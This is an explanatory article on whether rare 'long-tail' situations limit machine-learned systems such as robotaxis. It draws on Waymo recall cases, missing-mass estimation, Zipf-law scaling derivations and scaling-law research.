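# Long-Tail Coverage Limits of Training Data for Embodied and General AI Systems

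## What long-tail coverage means and why it is thought to limit learned systems

A self-driving car, a household robot and a program that does office work each spend most of their time on a small number of familiar situations. They also encounter many situations that are individually rare but together make up a noticeable share of the work. These rare situations are the long tail of the task. Machine learning systems get their skill from examples, which are scarce in the tail. Researchers disagree about whether more data will make such systems competent across a whole job, or whether the tail will always contain enough unfamiliar cases to keep them unreliable.

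One long-tail case occurred in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was improperly driving straight ahead in the shared center turn lane, pulling a backwards-facing pickup that stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was traveling in that lane and hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo (2024) explained that its software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck.

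Waymo gave no deeper cause in the filing, so we can only infer what part training data played. A learned controller is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to examples, whereas an older program would follow rules written by an engineer. It can learn from ordinary driving data what pickups and tow trucks look like, how quickly a car brakes, that a vehicle travels roughly where its body points, and that a trailer follows whatever pulls it. The last two patterns hold in almost every example, but they failed on this street. Unless the data included a pickup dragged backwards with its wheels turned, the controller could only extrapolate from vehicles that move differently.

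The second collision points to another limit, because the second car ran software fixed in advance and did not learn from the first car's mistake. Waymo made the correction in a new release, which it installed on all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January. This is how batch training works: a developer fits a model to data gathered beforehand, then uses it with its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) fixed. Continual learning would update the weights from new experience while the system is in use. In-context learning lies in between, since the model picks up a task from examples or feedback in its input without changing its weights.

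In imitation learning, engineers train a controller to copy recorded expert actions. Behaviour cloning is the simplest form. A vision-language-action model takes images and text as input and outputs actions for a robot or vehicle. Some systems also include a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action. Whatever its design, a controller on the road or in a kitchen works in a closed loop, in which its actions determine what it observes next, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that no expert recorded.

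### Rare on the road and rare in the data

An edge case is a rare situation that a system must handle although its training data contains few or no examples of it. People in the industry often use the term for anything odd on the road, which confuses rarity in the world with rarity in the training data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman distinguishes the two and counts a situation as an edge case if the training data under-represents it, however common it may be in the world. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it on rain or construction zones. Tech Brew (2026) listed robotaxis' trouble with school buses among mishaps too common to be edge cases, but by Koopman's definition the buses would qualify if the training data contained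 too few of them, or too few in the configurations that matter.

Coverage is the share of situations that arise in use, weighted by how often they occur, for which the training data contains relevant examples. Much of the dispute is about how similar an example must be to count as relevant.

Coverage can fall short through distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use, as when a company collects all its data on dry days and then sends cars out in the rain. Koopman distinguishes a damp road, which lies between the dry and wet conditions in the data, from a frozen or flooded one, which lies far outside both. The usual remedy is to collect the missing data, but gaps remain even when the data comes from exactly the right streets and seasons, because any sample misses most of what is sufficiently rare. Koopman compares this to trying to learn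 lottery payouts from a million Powerball tickets. The sample will almost certainly contain no grand prize, the outcome that buyers care about most.

The share of driving that counts as long tail depends on the definition. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduced a dataset that takes an older collection of driving scenes, nuScenes, as its reference, ranks types of scene by frequency and sets the boundary at 80 per cent of the cumulative total. Since 88 per cent of scenes take place in daylight, all night driving counts as long tail. Overtaking and lane changes do too. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of difficult scenes, used a far stricter standard. An automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent of the data, and human reviewers then rejected about 70 per cent of that, which left 0.03 per cent.

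Some edge cases involve a strange object, such as the stop signs Koopman has seen at naval air stations that tell drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters. Many more involve ordinary things in an unusual arrangement. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding up the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good dataset includes people, poles and signs, but the right action depends on whether the pole is set in the ground. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a similar case, the rolling roadblock, in which a California patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across every lane of a freeway to hold back traffic. The first one Hogan met confused him and he slowed down, whereas a Waymo car tried to drive past.

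### Why rare situations matter in aggregate

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation on the road, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet any particular kind about once a century, but would meet some unusual situation about every 100 miles. Fixing the software to handle one kind would remove only one ten-thousandth of the problem.

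Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used a related calculation to show that the failure rate alone is not enough to determine how hard the failures will be to remove. In the calculation, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring every 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing will turn up each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers will fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring every 100 billion miles, the same testing will turn up only 1 per cent of them. Fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

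The frequencies of real situations usually decline gradually from common to rare. In a common model, the i-th most frequent situation has probability proportional to i to the power −β. The Zipf exponent, β, determines how fast frequency falls with rank, and a value nearer 1 means a heavier tail. It also determines how quickly more data reduces the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next situation is of a kind absent from the data collected so far.

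Rare cases also differ in how much harm they can cause. The towed pickup was a mild case, but in 2026 Waymo recalled its cars over one that was potentially severe. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a higher-speed road might slow but not stop when it detected a lane that could be too flooded to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and came after a Waymo car entered an impassable flooded road in San Antonio, as Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported. The software could detect the water and still respond wrongly, so recognising a rare situation is not enough to show that a system can handle it.

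Because coverage weights situations by frequency, a system can have 99.9 per cent coverage and most of the danger may still lie in the 0.1 per cent it does not cover. The computer scientist Hector Levesque gives an extreme example in Nautilus' excerpt from *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*. He imagines a trillion numbers, nearly all small, except for 1,000 that are around 100 trillion each. The true average is 100,000. Someone who samples the numbers gets an average of about 100 after ten draws, 1,000 after a thousand and 10,000 after a million. After a billion draws the average is still 10,000 and looks settled, but it is a tenth of the true figure because the numbers that dominate the average turn up only once in a billion draws. If each number stood for the deaths that a new technology would cause in a year, this estimate would make the technology look much safer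 than it is.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage in its essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), and credits the division to Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity is a lack of more examples of a kind the developer already has, such as Wikipedia text. A shortage of quality is a lack of better demonstrations of the same skills, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. A shortage of coverage means the knowledge or skill is absent from the data. Forethought's examples are how to operate machines in a factory, and the steps for building a financial model in Excel when the existing data shows only finished models.

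Another million miles of dry motorway would add to the quantity of a self-driving car's training data, and recordings of more skilful drivers would improve its quality, but neither is likely to include a pickup dragged backwards. A fleet that drives further does meet more rare events, but it meets them slowly because most of each new mile repeats the old ones. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was relying on extra miles to add coverage when he wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" because reality has a very long tail, a remark quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Tesla's cars had passed that distance with the company's driving system engaged by May 2026, but according to Carscoops no unsupervised version was in sight.

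### The limiting argument

Several writers have concluded for reasons like these that machine learning as companies now practise it will not produce general competence. Their argument rests on four premises. The third refers to task scope, which is the range of places, objects, conditions and goals that a system has to handle.

1. Broad tasks have long tails.
2. A learned system is reliable only where its training data covers the situation.
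3. The data needed grows faster with task scope than the supply of data does.
4. Training on a fixed batch cannot close the gap.

If all four are true, a system trained once will keep failing at any broad task often enough to matter. The argument is consistent with success at narrow tasks, because a developer can reduce the scope until the data suffices. In driving, this reduced scope is called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which a self-driving system may operate. Waymo narrowed its domain when it tightened weather restrictions after the floods. Within such limits, its cars complete more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times, so any version of the argument that implies robotaxis cannot work at all is wrong.

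Levesque criticizes what he calls the engineering strategy, which is to handle the most common cases first and then add others until coverage passes some threshold, such as 99.9 per cent. He grants that this works for learning to walk, but argues that it fails for long-tailed phenomena because expertise that comes entirely from sampling may never cover the events that matter most.

In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus ties the reliability of machine learning to its training data, quoting his own 2016 interview remark that it depends on how similar the real world is to the training set. A person with little experience of parades can reason that they should stop and wait for a crowd in the street, but a car may have no similar example in its training data. Marcus also holds that more complicated domains have more unanticipated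 outliers, and he expects the same problem in medicine and with home robots. By 2023 he conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem than they were in 2016. That is what one would expect if data deals with the more common parts of the tail first, but it doesn't show how much of the tail data can eventually cover.

In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks used driving as a yardstick for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level abilities across the board. He argued that such a machine could drive, so AGI cannot arrive before cars that drive themselves anywhere. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, had forecast that the gradual arrival of these cars on the roads would take 30 to 50 years. The inference is sound if general intelligence includes driving on any road, but the date rests on one engineer's forecast. Brooks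 raised the long tail only in reply to a reader who had offered him a ride in a Tesla. He said that average performance does not include performance on edge cases, and that edge cases are what delay deployment.

Koopman is more guarded. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his note on a position paper, he writes that a heavy tail of surprises "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they appear. In his later essay he adds that the world keeps changing, which creates new edge cases as engineers deal with old ones. He does not expect a system to have encountered everything, since people also face edge cases and muddle through. His standard is that developers handle enough of the tail for the public to accept the remaining risk, which he thinks is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

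Outside driving, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the long-tail argument about ordinary jobs in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A worker does a hundred things a day that require judgement and context learned on the job, and these tasks vary from person to person and from day to day. He argues that no predefined set of skills would automate even a single job. Yet he expects AGI within a decade or two, from systems that learn as they work and pool what they learn. He objects to fixed training, and someone can accept the first three premises, as he does, and still be optimistic about AI.

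### Whether rare situations share structure

Opponents of the argument doubt that each rare situation is a separate lesson. If rare cases resemble one another in the ways that matter, practice on some of them will carry over to the rest. Suppose the 10,000 kinds of situation in the earlier example fall into 100 families of 100, and experience with any member of a family is enough for all of it. A car would then meet each family once every 10,000 miles, and a million miles of data would contain about 100 encounters with each. Each situation would be as rare as before, but very few would surprise the system. The developer therefore has to count separate lessons, which may be far fewer than the situations.

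Koopman's 2018 note accepts part of this, granting that engineers will gain something by generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situation. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), a developer's account of its own tools, goes further and argues that engineers can systematically identify and resolve rare failures, using training data generated to target each weakness. But in the example of the stop sign on its pole, two scenes look nearly the same and require different actions. Grouping situations into families therefore helps only if the situations in each family require the same response, and those that look alike to a camera may not. Targeted repairs may also fail. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that US regulators are investigating whether Waymo's update for stopped school buses failed,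 since most of the violations came after the company had installed it.

Forethought offers a different reply. It concedes that present systems generalise poorly to new situations and have low sample efficiency, meaning that they need a lot of data to reach a given level of skill. It treats these weaknesses as closely connected, since both leave a system weak wherever data is thin. But it distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, while the algorithm behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered both games from separate training. An algorithm as efficient as a human learner would not need millions of examples of every task, so the existing data shortage would matter much less. Forethought expects AI systems to discover such an algorithm once they surpass people at AI research, so its reply depends on an advance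 that has yet to happen.

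## How much data a long-tailed distribution requires

A developer can estimate how much of the tail a dataset has missed without knowing what the missing situations are. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to work by Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next sample will be of a new kind, is roughly the share of samples whose kind has appeared exactly once. If engineers sort a million driving clips by kind of situation and find 2,000 kinds with only one clip each, those clips make up 0.2 per cent of the data, so the next clip has about a 0.2 per cent chance of showing a new kind.

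This works because any of the million clips could equally well have arrived last. The last clip would have had no match among the other 999,999 only if it was one of the 2,000 one-offs, so the share of one-offs estimates how often a new clip is of a kind not seen before. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) shows that the expected share of one-offs among n samples exactly equals the expected unseen mass after n − 1 samples.

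The estimate assumes independent samples from the distribution the system will meet in use. Ten clips of the same roadworks from a single drive are not independent, and they make a kind that the fleet met only once look well represented. The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort the clips. If they separate stop signs on fixed poles from stop signs held by workers, more kinds will have a single clip and the estimated unseen mass will rise.

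Mossel and Ohannessian also proved that no method can estimate the unseen mass to within a small percentage for every possible distribution. Their proof uses tails that thin out very quickly, where two distributions can produce identical samples even though the unseen mass is 40 per cent larger in one than in the other. Good–Turing does work for heavy tails of the Zipf type, so developers can estimate how much their data is missing, although covering such tails takes a lot of data. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) showed that hardly any estimator could converge faster for these tails.

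### How fast the unseen mass falls

Forecasting the effect of more data requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the i-th commonest kind. The chance that this kind is still absent after n samples is $(1-p_i)^n$, and if it is absent it contributes $p_i$ to the unseen mass. Adding up all the kinds gives the expected unseen mass:

$$U(n)=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

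Kinds much commoner than one in n have almost certainly appeared by then, and kinds much rarer than one in n almost certainly have not. The sum is therefore close to the total probability of all the kinds rarer than one in n. Under Zipf's law $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, so the probability drops to 1/n at a rank k proportional to $n^{1/\beta}$. The total probability of everything beyond rank k is proportional to $k^{-(\beta-1)}$. Putting the two together:

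$$U(n)\propto \left(n^{1/\beta}\right)^{-(\beta-1)}=n^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$$

The derivation holds only for β greater than 1, since otherwise the probabilities of an endless list of kinds would add up to infinity. With β = 2 the unseen mass falls as $n^{-1/2}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. With β = 1.25 it falls as $n^{-1/5}$, and the same cut takes 100,000 times as much.

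*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives this law for one of the simplest possible learners, a program that stores every labelled example and looks up the answer when the same item recurs. It makes errors only on new items, so its error rate equals the unseen mass. By Hutter's formula, which includes the constants, a million samples leave about 0.09 per cent of the mass unseen if β is 2, 7.6 per cent if β is 1.25, and about a third if β is 1.1.

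The power law stops holding if the number of kinds is finite. Hutter tested it on the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the distinct words occurred only once. The law fitted reasonably well at first, but with more data the error fell faster than predicted, because the text contained a limited number of different words. Driving probably has no such limit, given Koopman's point that the world keeps producing new edge cases.

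A learner may also need to see a kind more than once. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes learning as a frontier that advances down the ranked list of patterns, with only the patterns before it learned. The frontier advances as $n^{1/\beta}$, which gives the same law as Hutter's. If the learner needs m sightings of each pattern, it needs about m times as much data to reach any given level of performance, but the exponent stays the same. With β = 2, for example, a system that needs 100 sightings requires about 100 times as much data as one that needs a single sighting, and its next tenfold improvement still takes 100 times as much data as the last.

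### Why learning a rare case may take more than seeing it

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, an essay published by Mobileye, that the rarer a case is, the more times a network must see it to learn it, because training on common cases disturbs what the network has learned about rare ones.

The analysis covers a small network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch to reduce the error on it. Nine in ten examples belong to one common type, whose label is picked at random from two equally likely options. This represents a road scene in which two actions are equally good and the recording shows only the one the driver took. The remaining tenth are rare examples, each with a fixed label, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law.

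Take a rare example with probability p. In T training steps it turns up about pT times and moves the relevant weights in the same direction each time, so the signal grows as pT. On most other steps the network trains on the common type, whose random labels push the weights one way and then the other. These pushes cancel on average but leave a net displacement that grows as the square root of T, as in a random walk. Only part of each push lies along the direction that matters for the rare example. That part is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, where d is the number of dimensions of the input, so the noise is about $\sqrt{T/d}$. The network learns the rare example reliably once the signal is at least comparable to the noise:

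$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p\sqrt{Td}\gtrsim 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

Suppose d is 1,000 and the case occurs once in a million examples. The case will probably appear within the first million or so steps, but learning it takes about a billion steps and 1,000 occurrences. A case ten times rarer takes 100 billion steps and 10,000 occurrences.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then combine this requirement with Zipf's law. The probability that a system has not learned the next situation falls as $T^{-(\beta-1)/(2\beta)}$, with an exponent half that of the unseen mass. The table compares the two, using Hutter's formula for the unseen mass.

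| Zipf exponent β | Mass unseen after a million samples | Data needed for a tenfold cut in unseen mass | Data needed for a tenfold cut in unlearned mass (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.25 | 7.6% | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |
| 1.1 | 34% | 100 billion times | 10²² times |

Noise raises the data requirement only for cases whose frequency p is below 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Below that threshold, the learning requirement, $1/(dp^2)$, exceeds the roughly 1/p steps needed to see a case. With 1,000 dimensions, noise adds no requirement for cases more common than one example in a thousand, and a larger d lowers the threshold.

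### What the signal-to-noise argument assumes

The labels of the rare examples matter most for the dispute about coverage. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow any choice of labels and suggest picking them independently at random, so knowing a thousand of them gives no information about the next. This assumption rules out transfer between rare cases. The result therefore describes how much data is needed if each rare case must be learned separately, but it is not evidence that each must be. Hutter's lookup table and the independent patterns of Zou and colleagues have the same limitation.

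The conclusion also depends on the training method. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's proof covers stochastic gradient descent with every example weighted equally, although they write of "fundamental information-theoretic limits", which would normally mean that the data does not contain enough information for any learner. When Hutter added noisy labels to his own model, the exponent for the Zipf tail did not change. His model is a lookup table with a separate record for each item, so noise in a common item cannot affect what it has stored about a rare one. The halved exponent therefore comes from how equally weighted gradient descent extracts information, rather than from a lack of information in the data.

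Developers can train in other ways. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that plain stochastic gradient descent makes slow progress on rare classes, and that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, does better. Giving the rare classes more weight also helped plain gradient descent. But changing the optimiser may not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analysed sign descent, a method related to Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. Sign descent scaled better than gradient descent on tails with an exponent of 1 or less, but worse on the lighter tails with exponents above 1, which are the ones Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analysed.

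Most of the effect would disappear without the coin-flip labels. If the common case had one right answer, the network would learn it, and both its errors and the updates to its weights would shrink. Some driving scenes do allow several acceptable actions, but labeling nine examples in ten by coin flip overstates how much choice a car has when it follows its lane at a steady speed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't measure this ambiguity or β for driving, so their result doesn't estimate how much data a real car needs.

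Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it sells an alternative to pure end-to-end learning, in which a single network learns to turn camera images into driving decisions. The essay ends by directing readers to the company's "Meteor agent" as a way around the problem. But its stated conclusion is moderate, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that end-to-end learning can work and say only that collecting more data brings diminishing returns, which already follows from the unseen-mass law.

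### The Chinchilla exponent

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present the Chinchilla law as real-world evidence of the slow progress they derive. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights) trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper also gave an equation relating a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, to its size and the amount of training data. According to the Mobileye essay, the error is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to a power below 0.1. Cutting the error a hundredfold would then take at least 10²⁰ times as much data.

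The published exponent is almost three times that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the fitted equation as

$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same fit, from more than 400 models. With an exponent of 0.28, a hundredfold cut in the part of the loss that depends on data takes about 14 million times as much data. That is still a huge amount, but it is trillions of times less than the essay claims. Later fits are steeper still. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found 0.35 on a different body of text, with the two exponents constrained to be equal. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the original data and got 0.37, or mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 when it fitted each model size separately.

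Tracking the whole loss, including the 1.69 that no amount of data can remove, can produce an exponent below 0.1. For a very large model, the equation predicts that going from 100 billion to a trillion tokens lowers the total loss from about 2.03 to 1.87, an apparent exponent of 0.04. This is a poor measure of how fast avoidable errors disappear. Slow scaling is still common, however. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, notes that exponents of around 0.1 appear across many architectures, tasks and datasets.

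The correct exponent, 0.28, is consistent with both accounts of the tail. It implies a β of about 1.4 if language models follow the unseen-mass law, or about 2.3 if they follow the halved law. Choosing between the laws would take an independent measurement of how often text requires each skill.

### What trained networks do with rare tasks

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) attempted such a measurement in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that a network's abilities consist of discrete units, or quanta, each either learned or not. A quantum might be a fact or a simple procedure such as addition. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and if the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the loss falls with more data at the same rate as the unseen mass. Improvement looks smooth only because it averages over many small jumps.

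To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 subtasks. Each input identifies a subtask and supplies 100 random bits, and the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The three bits depend on the subtask. The subtasks' frequencies followed Zipf's law with β = 1.4, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million samples. The networks learned each subtask fairly abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss declined smoothly with an exponent close to the predicted 0.29, not half that, 0.14. As in the Mobileye construction, the rare tasks were unrelated and the networks had a single hidden layer, but here the networks were trained with Adam and every question had one right answer. The experiment therefore supports the unseen-mass law for clean labels but does not test the effect of ambiguous ones.

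Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the same data exponent from a simplified model of this task. In their model, one example is enough to learn a skill, but only because the skills are built in and training just determines which ones to use. An ordinary network has to learn each skill from scratch, which takes several examples.

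The pattern is less clear in real language. When Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a certain model size. On most tokens it fell in several stages, which suggests that predicting one token depends on many quanta. They also sorted the models' behaviour into clusters and tentatively found that the clusters' frequencies roughly follow a power law consistent with the measured scaling.

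*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found a similar mixture in board games. Positions in AlphaZero's games follow Zipf's law, and the program's error is lowest on the most frequent positions, even though these are the hardest to analyse. But the error rises gradually with rarity, with no sharp frontier, probably because positions resemble one another and practice on one helps with others. In Oware and checkers, late positions that matter little to the result are unusually frequent. Larger networks got better at these positions but worse at more important early ones, and beyond a certain size they played worse, so training that follows frequency can neglect the cases that matter most.

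Brill explains why a list of tasks might follow a Zipf distribution, and when it would not. He imagines linking neighbouring points in the data whenever the same behaviour works for both. At a critical density of links, the data forms separate clusters whose sizes follow Zipf's law with β = 2, and a learner has to find each one. With more links, a single giant cluster forms, and one function describes most of the data. Performance then depends on how finely the examples cover that cluster, since there are few separate kinds left to miss. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes another departure from the simple law. When several layers of shared rules generate the data, error can stay high until there are enough examples to infer the rules, and then drop steeply.

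### One-off examples and model size

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that when data is long-tailed, a learner's best policy is to memorise every example that is the only one of its kind in the dataset, even though some may be labelling mistakes or freak events. From a single example in a dataset of n samples, the learner cannot distinguish a kind that will turn up about once in every n samples from one that will almost never return. The kinds that do return are numerous enough to matter in total, so memorising them is worthwhile even if the learner also memorises useless examples.

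Feldman's numerical example draws 50,000 samples from 50,000 kinds with β = 1, which is possible here because the list is finite. About 17 per cent of the samples are one-offs, so by the Good–Turing estimate about 17 per cent of new items will be of an unseen kind. The learner has to guess the class of these items, and with ten equally common classes it is wrong nine times in ten, which accounts for the error of about 15 per cent that Feldman gives for the best possible learner. Failing to fit the one-offs adds roughly another 7 percentage points. Feldman also cites privacy-preserving training, which prevents a network from memorising individual labels. It reduced accuracy on a standard set of house-number images from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent.

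According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), later experiments on images and language support Feldman's theory, though it is unclear how far its assumptions apply to more typical datasets. Memorised examples may also help more than his model allows. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can combine what it has memorised about separate rare examples to handle new combinations of them. If so, some unseen cases would require less data than the unseen-mass law implies.

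Whether a network keeps what it memorises depends partly on its size. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different widths on a mixture of simple tasks. In one experiment they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then presented it in a concentrated batch, keeping its overall frequency constant. The narrow networks learned the task briefly but lost it when training on the common tasks resumed, so they started almost from scratch each time. The wide networks retained part of what they had learned and built on it at the next encounter. A wide network can fit the common tasks closely, so those tasks then produce little error and barely change the weights that the rare task needs.

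This is the same kind of interference that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe, except that coin-flip labels would keep disturbing the weights however large the network was. Huang and colleagues came closer to that condition by training language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, where many next words are often acceptable. They inserted new tasks into the text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex, and their training showed less interference between tasks. These results give some reason to doubt Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's conjecture that interference would be worse in deep networks than in their one-layer model, but they do not measure how the data requirement grows as a task becomes rarer.

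Huang and colleagues also argue from scaling laws that more data cannot always make up for a small model. The Chinchilla exponents they quote, 0.46 and 0.51, do not match the published fit, but their conclusion holds with the published numbers too. If a model is more than about ten times larger than another and is trained on the amount of data that makes best use of its compute, it reaches a loss that the smaller one could not reach even with unlimited data. Feldman's analysis implies that compressing a model reduces accuracy most on the least frequent groups. A developer who shrinks a network to fit the computer in a car or robot may therefore lose accuracy on rare cases that the training data did cover.

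## How data needs grow when the task gets broader

The formulas for unseen mass give the effect of more data on a task of fixed scope. The third premise of the limiting argument is about widening the scope, for instance by taking a robotaxi from dry daytime streets into night, rain and unfamiliar cities. Each new condition can combine with the others, since rain can fall at night, on a motorway or during roadworks. How much data the wider task needs depends on how much a learner can infer about one combination from others.

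Suppose a driving scene has 10 factors, such as the weather, the light and the type of road, and each can take five values. There are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. If the system must learn each combination separately, it needs at least that many examples, and an eleventh factor multiplies this minimum by five. In general, under the same assumption, k factors with v values each require at least $v^k$ examples, so the minimum grows exponentially with k.

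The opposite assumption is that each factor has its own effect and the effects add up. A safe speed, for example, might be a base speed minus a fixed amount for rain, another for darkness and so on. The developer then needs one reference scene plus one for each alternative value of each factor. Ten factors with five values each require 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 scenes. In general, $k$ factors with $v$ values each require $1+k(v-1)$ scenes, so an eleventh factor adds only four.

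Varying one factor at a time doesn't show what two changes do together. Ice may matter little on a straight road but a great deal on a bend, and if the reference scene is a dry, straight road, none of the 41 scenes has both ice and a bend. A pairwise covering design is a list of scenes in which every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. The list can be short because each scene with ten factors contains 45 pairs of values. It needs at least 25 scenes, since two factors with five values each have 25 combinations, and 50 scenes are enough. A standard design with six columns, one per factor, covers six factors in exactly 25 scenes. It can be extended to ten factors by assigning each one a different cell in a six-by-six grid. In the first 25 scenes, each factor takes its values from the design column with the same number as its grid row. In the next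 25, it uses the design column with the same number as its grid column. Any two factors differ in grid row or grid column, so at least one of the two sets of 25 scenes contains all their combinations. The same method covers up to 36 factors in 50 scenes.

Seeing every pair may not be enough to learn what each pair does, because every scene mixes the effects of 45 pairs. If each pair has its own arbitrary effect in addition to the effects of the individual factors, there are 1 + 40 + 720 = 761 unknowns, and the learner needs at least 761 scenes to determine them. This minimum grows roughly as the square of the number of factors.

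| What the right response depends on | Scenes for 10 factors | Scenes for 11 factors | Growth with the number of factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each factor separately | 41 | 45 | Linear |
| Pairs, if one sighting of each is enough | 25 to 50 | 25 to 50 | Logarithmic |
| Pairs, if each has its own effect to work out | 761 | 925 | Quadratic |
| The whole combination | 9,765,625 | 48,828,125 | Exponential |

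These counts treat all combinations alike, whereas coverage weights them by frequency. Suppose each factor takes its most common value 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Scenes with at most two unusual values then make up 93 per cent of driving, and there are only 761 such combinations. The other 9.76 million combinations make up the remaining 7 per cent. With 20 factors instead of 10, the share of driving with three or more unusual values rises from 7 to 32 per cent. A broader task can therefore have a heavier tail even if no single factor varies more.

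### Continuous variation

Distance, speed and the angle of the sun vary continuously, so there is no list of combinations to count. The equivalent argument asks how closely the examples are packed. To halve the spacing between examples along a line takes twice as many of them, but on a surface it takes four times as many, and in d dimensions $2^d$ times. With n examples the spacing is therefore proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. A learner that copies the answer from the nearest example makes an error proportional to the spacing, and its squared error falls as $n^{-2/d}$. One that fits straight pieces between examples does better, and its squared error falls as $n^{-4/d}$. Brill summarises these results as

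$$\text{error}\propto n^{-c/d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\propto \text{error}^{-d/c}$$

where c is at least 2 for the first kind of learner and at least 4 for the second, which includes common types of neural network.

The larger d is, the more data each improvement takes. With c = 4, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10 times as much data in four dimensions, 100,000 times as much in 20 and 10 billion times as much in 40. The value of d is the number of independent ways the data varies, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels in an image. Brill notes that building a known symmetry into a model can reduce d further. For example, if the model treats a pedestrian the same way wherever they appear in the picture, position need not count as a dimension.

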